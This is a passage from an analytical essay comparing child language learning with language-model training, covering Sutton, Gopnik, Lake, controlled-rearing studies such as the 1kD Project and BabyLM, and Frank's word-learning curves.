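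This argument is about today's systems, since Dupoux and colleagues want to build a machine with its own System M by copying evolution. A set of numbers, φ, would act as a genome, setting how Systems A and B start out and how System M is wired. The machine would then live a simulated life in which only A and B learn, and an outer program would adjust φ according to how well that life went. Because each life gives the outer program only one data point, it would have to run millions of them. Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. Until someone builds one, nobody can check whether adding a System M would make a machine learn much more like a child.

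### Sutton's objection to imitation

Sutton makes a more radical complaint in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that a language model learns from examples of what a person did in some situation, while animals never get such examples and learn by trying things and seeing what happens. An infant waving its arms has no target for where they should go. "Squirrels don't go to school," he says, and he thinks that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding people.

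He also denies that language models have goals. Predicting the next token doesn't change which token comes next, so in his view the model isn't trying to make anything happen. Without a goal, no action is better than another, and a model in use can't find out that its output was wrong. He concludes that training on human text is the wrong place to start, even for a system that will later learn from experience.

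Patel replies with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Someone living in the Arctic can't work out from scratch how to make the bait, find a seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. Generations worked out these steps, and a young hunter has to begin by copying an elder. Sutton accepts the example but regards such copying as a small addition to trial and error.

Part of the disagreement comes from using "imitation" for different things. A girl watching her grandfather sees his hands move, but she doesn't see the commands his brain sends to his muscles. She has to find her own commands to produce a similar result with arms shorter than his. Dupoux and colleagues call this the retargeting problem. A language model in pretraining doesn't face it, because the text gives it the exact output it should have produced. Sutton is therefore right that children rarely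 get that kind of instruction, but he goes too far when he says no basic animal learning process is imitation. Dupoux and colleagues cite studies that document imitation in children and several other species. They also cite evidence that favours Sutton's account of infancy. Infants' first sounds don't resemble the speech around them, and even babies with hearing loss make those sounds.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel adds that predicting text is really reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which the model guesses one token and gets a reward based on how good the guess was. This comparison overstates how similar the two methods are. If a model has 128,000 tokens to choose from and no idea which comes next, pretraining still shows it the correct token every time. If it got only a reward for guessing correctly, it would almost always learn just that one of the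 128,000 was wrong.

Patel's claim that imitation can prepare a system to learn from experience is better supported. Models that have achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad were trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and he argues that they couldn't have started on those problems without first learning from human text. This doesn't settle whether they would do better with a different start. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became superhuman after starting with human games, but AlphaZero became even better without them. Karpathy warns against reading too much into this, because Go is a small, closed world in which even random play produces legal games.

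Sutton's objection applies only to systems trained on human text. He is confident that machines can learn from experience as animals do. How people learn from experience is less clear. In an October 2025 interview (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy*), Karpathy suggests that people learn from rewards mainly in simple physical skills, such as throwing a ball, and seldom in solving problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, saying that he predicts people, including himself, better when he assumes that rewards also shape their thinking. Neither offers much evidence for his view.

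### Learning after training has ended

A deployed language model is like the patient with the damaged hippocampus because its weights are fixed after training. Karpathy describes it as starting up from those weights, processing tokens and then dying.

However, a model can adapt a good deal within one conversation. For example, someone can describe an invented card game to a model and then play it with the model. In the Karpathy interview, Patel roughly compares how much a model stores in its weights with how much it stores while processing a text. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token. When the same model processes a text in use, it stores about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, which is 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year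 ago, and the working data to what a person is holding in mind.

These figures measure storage space, not learning. A token chosen from 128,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits of information, so nearly all of the 320 kilobytes must reflect the surrounding text and what the model had already learned. The comparison explains why a model answers better about a chapter just pasted in than about one from its training data. It doesn't show that the model has learned 35 million times as much from the pasted chapter.

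Some products keep notes between conversations, much as people with amnesia use notebooks. A notebook can remind someone of an appointment but is little help in playing the violin, because nobody can write down everything a violinist learns through practice. Notes may therefore make up for a model's fixed weights when it needs to learn facts or instructions, but they seem less promising for skills that take long practice.

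Updating the weights during use would deal with the problem more directly. Patel suggests giving a model a tool to fine-tune itself and using reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing good material. He says he doesn't know how well this would work, and researchers have told him that simply training a model on everything it encounters works badly. Dupoux and colleagues list many recent methods for adapting models while they run, but regard these as minor variations on a rigid system, in contrast to a child, who can learn a whole language while going about her life. Fixed weights are therefore a real difference between people and today's models, but they are a design choice that engineers are already trying to reverse.

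### A protected childhood

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that human intelligence depends on having been a child. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, she points out that across a wide range of species, those with longer childhoods tend to be more intelligent and flexible as adults. She explains this by a conflict every learner faces between exploiting what it already knows, which brings immediate rewards, and exploring alternatives, which mostly fail but occasionally turn up something much better. Animals with long childhoods deal with this conflict by exploring first, while their parents feed them and protect them from the consequences of their mistakes.

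Gopnik calls childhood a "high-temperature search". The term comes from simulated annealing, a standard method of solving problems by computer, in which a program makes random changes to a solution. It keeps every change that improves the solution, and keeps one that makes it worse by an amount Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. If Δ is 1, the program keeps 61 percent of such changes at temperature 2, but fewer than 1 percent at temperature 0.2. A high temperature lets the search range widely and escape dead ends, while a low one makes it settle on the best solution nearby. Programmers therefore start at a high temperature and lower it slowly, and Gopnik thinks human development evolved to follow the same schedule. If she is right, a machine trained towards fixed targets from the start misses the stage that makes people inventive.

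Training is like a very safe childhood, because a network can make billions of errors with no consequence except the electricity used. Developers also tend to make large adjustments to the weights early on and smaller ones later, which Dupoux and colleagues compare to the periods in childhood when parts of the brain are especially changeable. But the network trains on whatever text comes next and can't choose what to explore, as a four-year-old does when she puts a shoe in the bath to see whether it floats.

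The comparison between species also does not show whether long childhoods produce flexible adults. Large brains may explain both, since they may take longer to grow and also make adults more flexible. Even if evolution did use long childhoods to produce flexible adults, machines may become flexible in other ways. The argument is therefore strongest against systems whose makers choose everything they learn from. Researchers have already built programs that get an internal reward for novelty, as in developmental robotics, although Dupoux and colleagues say most of the successes so far have been in video games.

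### Minds or cultural technologies

Gopnik also doubts that a language model is the sort of thing that could have a childhood. The Templeton Foundation quotes her on the legend of the golem, a clay creature that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. She thinks most stories about AI follow this legend and misdescribe current systems. She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers boil a stone and persuade each villager to add a carrot or an onion, and everyone then admires the soup as if the stone had made it. In her version, the stone is the algorithm and the vegetables are all the text and judgments that people supply.

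*What if AI is not actually intelligent?* (Eagleman, 2025) discusses the view that language models are cultural technologies, which, like the printing press, pass on what people have found out. If that is right, asking whether a language model develops like a child is rather like asking whether an encyclopedia does. An encyclopedia gets better with each edition, and it may cover animals before law, but we can't learn from this how a mind grows.

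The term "cultural technology" describes pretraining well, because the model gets almost everything from people at that stage. It fits later training less well. Unlike an encyclopedia, a model can try out proofs, and through reinforcement learning on them it can come to use methods that were rare or absent in the text it learned from. AlphaZero was not a cultural technology, because it had no human games to pass on.

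Like models, people also rely on other people's discoveries. As Patel points out, none of us invented the language we speak or most of the knowledge behind our phones. Gopnik's distinction is about how much a learner can add to what it inherits, so evidence about what models discover can support or undermine it. Her group's experiments, which gave children and models the same problems, provide some of that evidence. Her argument doesn't apply to a machine that learns without human data.

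### Missing starting knowledge

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues drew on research into infants' core knowledge, which they called "start-up software". They argued that a humanlike machine would need something equivalent, especially an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, and that it should also build models of what causes what and make new concepts by combining old ones.

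Lake and colleagues used the example of Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A leading game-playing network of the time had about 924 hours of practice and still played far worse than a person who had practised for two. The person could see at once that the floes were things to stand on and that the water was dangerous. People can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, whereas the network would have needed retraining. Lake and colleagues inferred that networks without this starting knowledge were learning something different from what people learn, even when their scores were similar.

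Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, apply the argument to language models. They think models are unreliable at complex tasks because their complex abilities aren't built on simple ones. They cite GPT-4o, a 2024 model that did nearly as well as people at judging intentions but failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which some three-year-olds can do. But they report that models generally did much better on simple abilities than on complex ones, which is the opposite of what their argument requires.

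Lake and colleagues agree with Sutton that current systems learn differently from people, but propose the opposite remedy. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, quoted by Luo and colleagues, urges researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space and objects, and to build in only methods for discovering such things. Sutton's own example, the squirrel, counts against this advice because a squirrel has a great deal built in. So does a newborn zebra, which, as Karpathy points out in *Animals vs Ghosts*, can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do so that early if it had to learn to run by twitching its muscles at random.

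Karpathy uses the zebra to argue that machines also need a good starting point, and that pretraining, which he calls "our crappy evolution", supplies one. Patel objects that evolution passes on a way to acquire knowledge more than knowledge itself, and points to the same limit on the genome that Zador calculated. Karpathy answers that pretraining both fills the network with facts and produces general procedures, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove most of them, leaving what he calls the "cognitive core".

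This reply answers part of the argument. Pretraining does save a model from starting its later training from nothing, as evolution does for the zebra, but it gives the model a different start. The zebra inherits abilities for dealing with the ground, its legs and its mother, while a language model gets knowledge of how people write. A model may be able to make up for this difference. Philosophers call a mental ability multiply realizable if quite different mechanisms can produce it. If reasoning about objects is such an ability, a machine might do it well without first having an infant's version. Luo and colleagues also argue that nothing in the basic design of current models rules out core knowledge, and they propose generating large amounts of training data to teach it. Developers might therefore be able to supply the starting knowledge that today's models lack.

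### Copies, speed and bodies

A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run an exact copy, which nobody can do with a brain. A person who can add has to teach the skill to someone else, who then needs hundreds of exercises to learn it. Copies of a network can also share what they learn during training. Developers give each copy different data, average the adjustments computed from that data, and apply the average to every copy, so they all benefit from text that only one of them processed. After training, a thousand copies working for eight hours do as many hours of work as one person does in about four years.

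Machines may also run faster than people. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip performs billions of operations in that time. The difference in overall speed is smaller than those figures suggest, because a large model has to use billions of weights to produce a single token. But engineers can speed up a model by buying better chips, which isn't possible with a brain.

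These differences hold for practically any digital machine, but they don't by themselves give it an alien way of thinking. Suppose engineers simulated a particular woman's brain in every detail that matters. They could copy the simulation, pause it or run it at ten times her speed, but by assumption it would reason, joke and grieve as she does. The hardware would first change its circumstances. If one copy made a promise, it would be unclear whether the others had to keep it, and a copy with a recent backup would have less to lose by being reckless. Over time, such circumstances could change what a mind cares about, and a mind that had always lived in them might never acquire some of the fears and loyalties that people have.

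Whether a machine has a body is a design choice. A child's body helps to organise her learning. Dupoux and colleagues describe a common view that newborns' blurred vision and muscles that move together limit what they have to deal with, so the task becomes harder only as they grow. Hunger and pain also direct a child's attention. A language model has nothing like this, but engineers could build a robot whose battery charge and damage influence what it learns. Dupoux and colleagues warn that signals that worked like pain or fear would raise the question of whether the robot had moral status.

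Fixed weights are also a design choice. As long as the weights stay the same, a thousand copies of a model remain one model in a thousand conversations. If each copy kept learning from its own experience, as a person does, the copies would gradually become different individuals. Their makers could then try to merge them by combining what they had learned, which can't be done with people.

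## Models trained on what children hear and see

Children and language models differ both in how they learn and in what they learn from. When a model does something that no child would do, either difference could be the cause. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model a child's input. They record what a child hears or sees, then train a network with random starting weights on only those recordings. This method is called controlled rearing, after experiments in which scientists raise animals in chosen surroundings, such as raising monkeys without letting them see a face.

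### What controlled rearing can show

Nativists, most famously the linguist Noam Chomsky, hold that what children hear is too sparse and messy to explain what they end up knowing, so some knowledge of how language works must be inborn. Their opponents think general learning abilities are enough. The strong form of the nativist claim is that no learner that starts without knowledge of language could learn what children learn from the same input, so a single network that does so is a counterexample.

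A network that learns words from recordings of what a toddler sees and hears shows that words can be learned this way, but toddlers may learn them differently. Similarly, the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl sailed a balsa raft from Peru to Polynesia in 1947 because he believed that South Americans had settled the islands. He proved that people could have made the crossing, but later evidence from languages, archaeology and genes shows that the settlers came from the west.

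Failure is harder to interpret. If a network learns nothing from a child's recordings, what the child saw and heard may contain too little information, the network may be a poor learner, or the recordings may lack something the child used, such as the feel of a cup. Success is also weaker evidence if the network had help that the child didn't. For example, written transcripts show where each word begins and ends, while speech mostly has no pauses between words.

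Controlled rearing is most useful when researchers change the input and train the network again. They could not ethically halve what a baby hears for two years, but running the same experiment on a network takes only a few days of computing. The result can suggest what to look for in children.

### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues asked how much a fairly generic network could learn about word meanings from one child's experience. The child, Sam, lived in Australia and wore a helmet camera on and off from the age of six months until just after his second birthday. According to MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024), the researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1 percent of his waking hours. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 things people said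 around him.

Learning what "ball" means from such material is hard because the living room also contains a couch, a snack cup and a pile of laundry, and the word could refer to any of them, or to a colour or a shape. Often the child isn't looking at the thing someone mentions. In one frame Sam looks at a shape sorter while a parent says, "You like the string."

The model turns each frame into a list of numbers and each utterance into another list, and then measures how similar the two lists are. Training pulls together the lists for things that occurred together and pushes apart the lists for things that didn't. In the usual version of this method, if s₁ is the similarity between an utterance and its own frame, and s₂ to sₙ are its similarities to other frames, the loss is

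−log [e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))].

If all four frames have equal scores, the fraction is a quarter and the loss is 2 bits. If s₁ is larger than each of the others by 2, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to about half a bit. A mismatched pair, like the string and the shape sorter, moves the weights in the wrong direction. But such errors are scattered over many objects, while "ball" occurs with balls more often than with any other object.

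To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four pictures and counted how often it matched the word to the right picture. It chose correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, did only slightly better. On pictures of new examples from outside Sam's recordings, the first model's score fell to about 35 percent.

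This result is good evidence against the view that children need inborn knowledge of language to connect any words with objects. It covers only a small part of word learning, since names for visible things are the easiest case and a word like "because" doesn't refer to anything a camera can record. The model also worked from transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from a stream of sound, as infants must before they can attach meanings to them.

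### A thousand days at home

A Princeton University group led by the neuroscientist Uri Hasson is working on the problem of sound, with far more data. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) describe putting cameras and microphones in the main living areas of 15 American homes with 17 infants in total. The devices ran for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days and produced about 1.18 million hours of recordings, counting each device separately.

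Few families would agree to this without some control over the recordings. The researchers waited two weeks before processing the recordings so that parents could ask for deletions. Families made 101 requests, covering 297 hours. The children can have their own recordings deleted when they turn 18.

Earlier projects mostly recorded a few hours, or at most dozens, in each household, so researchers often pooled recordings from many children to get enough data. Raviv and colleagues found that each household has a stable vocabulary of its own, which occasional sampling misses. A pooled collection therefore describes an average across homes that doesn't match any real child's home. If a model learns from it, we can't say that any one child's input would have been enough.

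The Princeton recordings also have gaps, because the equipment covered two to five rooms per home and missed what the children heard at nursery, in the car or at the park. Still, they captured much more of the speech one child hears than a head camera does when worn for 1 percent of the child's waking hours.

### Learning words from sound

Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight of these children. Each child's recordings ran from 1,900 to 6,600 hours, or roughly 6 to 27 million words. The researchers posted a preprint in March 2026, and *Science* has since published the paper, according to Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, a report on the Russian science site N + 1. The figures below come from the preprint.

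Each model has two networks, both starting from random weights. The first, the encoder, cuts speech into 20-millisecond slices and gives each slice one of 512 labels. During training, the program hides 80 percent of the sound's features, and the encoder has to predict the labels that another copy of it, working from the complete sound, gives to the hidden parts. Slices that sound alike and occur in similar surroundings come to share labels, although nobody tells the encoder which sounds English uses.

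The second network, the decoder, receives the string of labels and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next token. If a family says "Do you want some milk?" every morning, the decoder gradually learns to predict the rest of "milk" from its first sounds. When it can reliably predict a whole stretch of sound, the program adds that stretch to a dictionary of learned words.

Developers usually shuffle training data, but Raviv and colleagues presented the speech in the order the child heard it. They also increased the daily amount from two hours in the early months to eight hours by the age of 14 months, because babies stay awake longer as they grow. The recordings yielded between 3 and 7.5 hours of usable speech a day, so a day of the model's training can't always match a calendar day.

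### Rehearsal at the end of the day

A network that learns from a sequence of experiences tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. The Princeton group added replay to reduce this. After going through a day's speech once, the training program draws a sample of earlier speech of the same length, with recent days more likely to be chosen, and trains the model on it. The program repeats this until the model has trained on between 25 and 40 batches of this length, counting the new speech as one.

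The researchers tested different amounts of replay on the model for a girl they call Coral. With one to five rounds of replay a day, the model struggled to learn words. About 25 to 30 rounds were enough for it to keep pace with her, and more added little.

Raviv and colleagues compare replay to sleep. Recordings from animals show that groups of cells in the hippocampus that were active during the day become active again during sleep, and there is evidence that infants generalise the meanings of new words while they sleep. But the comparison is rather loose because the model replays so much. At eight hours of speech a day, 25 times a day's speech is 200 hours, of which 192 are replayed between one day and the next. To match that, a toddler who slept for 12 hours would have to replay speech all night at 16 times its original speed. Brains can replay events faster than they happened, but nobody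 has shown that infants rehearse what they hear on anything like this scale.

Replay protects what the network has already learned, but it also gives the network more training. If the number of weight adjustments per hour of speech presented stays the same, presenting the speech once instead of 25 times removes 96 percent of the adjustments. A network with so little training might fail however its data were arranged. Testing whether replay itself helps would require comparing models trained with the same number of adjustments, with and without replay of earlier days' speech.

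The experiment shows that one pass through the speech a child hears is too little for this particular network. Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year, and her model processed 25 times as many, counting repeats, or about 250 million. Whether Coral needed a comparable amount depends on how much rehearsal her brain does, which is unknown.

### How closely the models matched the children

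A phoneme is a sound that can distinguish one word from another, like the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". The researchers counted a phoneme as learned once at least 30 percent of its occurrences had labels that applied mostly to that phoneme. By this rather lenient standard, Coral's model had learned 38 of the 39 phonemes of English by about 15 months, all except the middle consonant of "measure", which was too rare in her recordings. Across all eight children, the models learned between 36 and 38.

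These results show that a model can learn the sound categories of English from one family's speech without anyone building them in. Infants, however, can tell many speech sounds apart at birth, including some that their own language doesn't use, and they get worse at distinguishing foreign sounds during their first year. A network with random weights starts without these abilities and can only improve.

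To compare word learning in the models and in children, the researchers used 649 words from a standard questionnaire on which parents tick the words their child understands. A model counted as knowing a word once it had confidently predicted the sounds over at least 90 percent of the word's length on 15 occasions. The speech used for this test always came from the week after the latest training data. On average, the models reached vocabulary sizes from 10 to 90 percent of the list within about 22 days of when the children did. The best match was within 15 days and the worst within 56. The models also learned thousands of words that weren't on the list.

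The two measures are quite different, despite the striking match. When Coral's parents ticked "dog", they meant that she understood the word, which she had perhaps shown by looking round for the dog. Her model had received only sound. It could complete the sound of "dog" in a familiar sentence, as people can sing along to a song in a language they don't speak.

The children's curves are also partly estimates. Parents stopped reporting comprehension when their child was 16 months old, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the earlier reports and extended it. Coral's fitted curve gives 91 words at 12 months and 632 at 24 months. If the curve is logistic, like the learning curves of deep linear networks, she knew half the list at almost exactly 16 months, so her parents' reports cover only the lower half of the curve. The rest is a projection towards a ceiling that the researchers chose.

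### Help that the children didn't have

The Princeton group also adjusted three settings separately for each child, and two of them came directly from the child's own progress. The first was how often the model's weights changed. The researchers wanted about 100,000 changes to have taken place by the age at which the child understood 50 words, since the encoder needs roughly that many to settle down. They therefore set the number of updates per hour of speech to

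U = 100,000 / (H × X),

where H is the number of hours of speech up to that age and X is the number of daily helpings.

In a hypothetical example, Maya understands 50 words at 9 months and Leo at 13 months. If the daily hours of speech rise steadily from two at the age of 2 months to eight at 14 months, Maya has heard about 790 hours and Leo about 1,570 by those ages. With 25 portions of training data a day, Maya's model gets about five updates per hour of speech and Leo's about two and a half. The researchers used Leo's slower progress to set his model's pace, so it will learn more slowly than Maya's.

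The second setting controlled when the decoder began to learn at full speed. The researchers held back its learning rate at first so that the encoder could settle, then raised it along an S-shaped curve whose midpoint was the age when the child knew about half the words on the list. The third setting was the amount of replay. They tried four values and chose the one that gave the best match to the child.

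The children reached the halfway point at ages ranging from 12 to 22 months, and their models reached it at similar ages. Raviv and colleagues treat the fitted settings as stand-ins for differences in how children learn, which is a reasonable hypothesis. But the researchers used the children's ages to set up the models, so the match can't count as a successful prediction. The schedule also held word learning back, so it isn't surprising that sounds came before words. It may also explain part of the models' late surge in vocabulary, a pattern Frank found in children but not in ordinary language models.

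Some of the results depend less on these settings. The models and the children learned nouns in a similar order, especially where the recordings covered a longer period, and none of the three settings specifies that order. Word frequency could explain much of the agreement, since both a child and a model have more chances to learn a noun that comes up at every meal. The models were less successful at matching how steeply each child's vocabulary grew, as they tended to start slightly late and then learn faster than the child had.

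The models were trained on clearer speech than the children heard. Real recordings are full of echoes, dishwasher noise and people talking over one another. Raviv and colleagues had software transcribe the speech and then read the transcripts aloud in clean synthetic voices. Each model received speech in eight adult female voices, one of which imitated the child's mother and made up 30 percent of the speech. Another program transcribed each synthetic passage, and if its transcript differed too much from the original, the software generated the passage again.

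Each model began with no knowledge of English, but other software with extensive knowledge of English had cleaned up the material the model learned from. The researchers acknowledge this simplification and left the first two months of each model's development empty to represent the time needed to learn to separate speech from noise. The clean-up also deprived the models of the natural melody and rhythm of the original speech, which may help infants find words.

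The clearest sign that the model learns less efficiently than a child is how it performs when trained on less speech. With 70 percent of the daily speech, Coral's model learned about 90 percent as many of the questionnaire's words as it did with the full amount. With 30 percent it learned only 80 of the 649 words by the age of 24 months, and with 10 percent it learned none. The researchers take these results as evidence that language learning needs a rich environment. But 30 percent of Coral's speech is still about 250,000 words a month, well within the range that Frank estimates for children, and ordinary two-year-olds who hear that much understand far more than 80 words. The model might do better if the researchers readjusted it for less speech, but in its current form it needs more speech than most homes provide.

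### Grammar and knowledge of the world

Most research on whether models can learn grammar from a child-sized amount of language has used text. The best-known effort is BabyLM, a competition begun in 2023, in which entrants train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Many of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent.

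DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, an article on a Turkish technology site, reports that BabyLM's models learned a good deal of syntax from this limited data, which it describes as roughly the amount a ten-year-old has encountered. By Frank's estimates, a child who hears a great deal of speech would need a little over eight years to hear 100 million words, and one who hears very little would need more than eighty. Children have mastered most of their language's grammar by about five, so the larger limit is generous. But it is still thousands of times smaller than the data behind commercial models, so those models must need most of their text for things other than basic grammar.

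The competition has also tested whether it helps to teach models the way children are taught. Many of the first entrants arranged their text from simple to complex, as parents and schools roughly do, but most got little or no benefit. When the organisers added a category with images in 2024, no entry in it beat their own models. These results cover only the systems people have tried, and they are weak evidence about whether children benefit from starting with simple language or seeing pictures, because a child can ask what a picture shows.

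BabyLM's training text includes books and other writing that toddlers don't read. *Baby Scale*, a study from March 2026, used speech recorded in 20 families, which is closer to what children hear. Its models' grammar improved with more data, but their performance on tests of world knowledge stayed at chance.

This difference may arise because every sentence a parent says is an example of grammar, whatever it is about, while people seldom mention what everyone in the room can see. A toddler who has often dropped a spoon from her high chair doesn't need to be told that it falls. A model trained on what her parents said gets only "Oh no, not again!", which mentions neither the spoon nor the fall. Text written for strangers explains more, which may be one reason why models trained on the web learn so many everyday facts.

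Missing sights may not be the whole problem, because models also have difficulty with video of what children see. In 2026, researchers at Meta, Stanford University, the University of Tokyo and the École normale supérieure in France set up the EgoBabyVLM Challenge. It tests how well models that combine images and text handle about a thousand hours of footage from cameras on the heads of babies and young children, some sixteen times as much as Vong and colleagues had from Sam. DonanımHaber reports that even advanced models did worse than expected on this footage, compared with the tidy datasets that developers normally use.

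The researchers see this as a sign that babies' brains learn by different mechanisms. They may be right, but the failure could have other explanations. Web captions usually describe the picture beside them, while a parent may be talking about lunch as the child stares at the cat. A head camera also records what a child sees but not what she feels or is trying to do. Two toddlers could produce much the same video of a tower falling over, even if one was trying to build it higher and the other to knock it down.

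Some developmental psychologists think that a child's own activity is central to language too. Corporaal's *Why Children Learn Language Faster Than AI* presents the work of Caroline Rowland and colleagues, who argue that future theories should be constructivist and explain how children build up a language system for themselves. If they are right, even a perfect recording of what a child hears and sees would miss part of how she learns, because what her father says next often depends on what she has just done. A model trained on the recording can't point at the cat and change the conversation. Raviv and colleagues want to build a model that can act, and Кузнецова–Фантони reports plans to add gestures and facial expressions first.

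Researchers have so far used child-sized input to teach networks most of the sounds of English, the sound patterns of thousands of words, the names of some everyday objects and a good deal of grammar. They did this in separate systems, each with a different part of the problem already solved for it. Coral's model can predict the word "ball" but hasn't learned what a ball is. Sam's model can pick out a ball in a picture, but someone has to write the word down for it. Neither can follow a request to fetch the ball from under the couch. An ordinary two-year-old can, and doing so takes some understanding of what the other person wants and of where things go when they roll out of sight.

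## The learning curves of children and language models

Testing a child once, at age two, reveals little about how she learned what she knows, so developmental psychologists test the same children repeatedly and plot learning curves. Researchers can do the same with a language model by giving the same test to each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. They can then compare how fast the child and the model improve, which abilities improve first, and whether the curves have similar shapes, such as a dip in performance before it improves. Many take a shared shape as a clue to a shared mechanism.

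### When a model counts as knowing a word

Parents can record on the questionnaire both the words a child says and those she understands. Language models need a different test. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen devised one that later researchers have adopted. They took 611 words from the parents' questionnaire and measured each model's surprisal (its loss on a single word) throughout training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's falling surprisal and counted the word as learned when the curve crossed a cutoff. The usual cutoff is halfway between the highest and lowest surprisal. Child researchers similarly define a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it.

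Suppose a model's surprisal at "eat" starts at 15 bits and eventually falls to 5. The cutoff is then 10 bits, so the model counts as having learned "eat" once it gives the word a probability of about one in a thousand where it occurs. For a very common word, the model may reach the cutoff without using the context at all. If one word in fifty is "you", a model that gives "you" that probability everywhere has a surprisal of less than 6 bits at the word. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports, as Chang and Bergen did, that the curves level off for a while at about the surprisal that word frequency alone would give. It also averages over a range of stricter cutoffs.

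In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call a rule like this a linking hypothesis, because it links something a model produces to something psychologists measure in people. They warn that models may closely match people under one linking hypothesis but not under another.

### Children's accelerating returns

Frank analysed questionnaires about 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, from three American datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. He included children only if their parents had filled in at least three questionnaires, because a single one can't show whether a child with a large vocabulary has always learned efficiently or has recently sped up.

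His model treats each word as a bucket and each hearing of the word as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child says the word. He wanted to know whether the drops stay the same size as the child grows. In the model, the probability that a child says a word is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ the ability of the child. At an age of t months, her ability is

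θ(t) = ξ + κ log(t/18) + log H.

Here ξ is her efficiency as a learner, with 18 months as the reference age, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets at 365. The exponent κ measures acceleration. The odds of saying the word, P/(1 − P), equal e^(θ − δ), so they grow in proportion to t^κ. If a child hears speech at a constant rate, she has heard twice as much by 24 months as by 12. With κ = 1, her odds of saying any given word also double, and each hearing contributes equally. With a larger κ, Frank argues, later hearings contribute more.

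Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. At κ = 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies her odds of saying a word by 2^10.6, or about 1,550. Suppose that at 12 months her odds of saying "duck" are 1 to 100. At 24 months she has a 2 percent chance of saying it if κ is 1, and a 94 percent chance if κ is 10.6.

The model with κ fixed at 1 fits real children badly. Its best fit to the parents' answers spread the ages at which children learn the listed words from 5 months to 21 years. Frank also used the models to predict the next questionnaire for Norwegian children with at least five earlier ones, and allowing acceleration improved the prediction for 92 percent of them. However, the data were too sparse to measure any one child's acceleration reliably.

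A child's learning curve can be steep even if every hearing of a word counts equally. Suppose a child starts to say "duck" the fiftieth time she hears it, and she hears it at random moments, three times a month on average. The chance that she has heard it at least fifty times is less than 2 percent at 12 months and more than 99 percent at 24 months. Her curve is even steeper than the one for κ = 10.6. Frank's equation would describe her in much the same way as a child for whom later hearings counted for more.

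Other evidence from Frank helps separate these possibilities. He used transcripts of speech to children to estimate how often a child has heard each word by the age at which half of children say it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, he writes, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo. If every hearing counted equally, there would be no reason for words learned later to need fewer. The number of hearings needed falls with age most clearly for nouns, where age of acquisition accounts for 38 percent of the variation in the estimated number. For verbs, descriptive words and function words such as "the", the figure is between 3 and 13 percent. The evidence that word learning accelerates is therefore good for nouns and weaker for other words.

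### Constant returns in language models

For comparison, Frank trained the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 24 million words of conversation with English-speaking children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. He fitted Chang and Bergen's curves to 609 words. The steepness of each curve has the same units as κ. The median steepness was 1.16, and half the words fell between 0.93 and 1.46.

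These models were trained on the same text up to 20 times, whereas a child keeps hearing new sentences. Frank therefore trained another 180 models from scratch on 18 amounts of text, from half a million to 24 million words, and treated the amounts as stages of growth. Learning didn't accelerate across these stages either. The four network designs that Chang and Bergen had studied gave similar values, so the result wasn't specific to GPT-2.

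Frank had used different formulas for children and models, so he checked whether this explained the gap. He applied the models' formula to the children by plotting, for each word, the share of children who didn't yet say it. The medians fell to between 6.3 and 10.2. Averaging across children should lower them somewhat, because if one child learns "duck" at 13 months and another at 20, the average curve climbs more slowly than either child's. When he corrected for this, the medians rose to between 10.4 and 13.8.

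The models' progress followed a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the amount of training data:

L = E + B/D^β.

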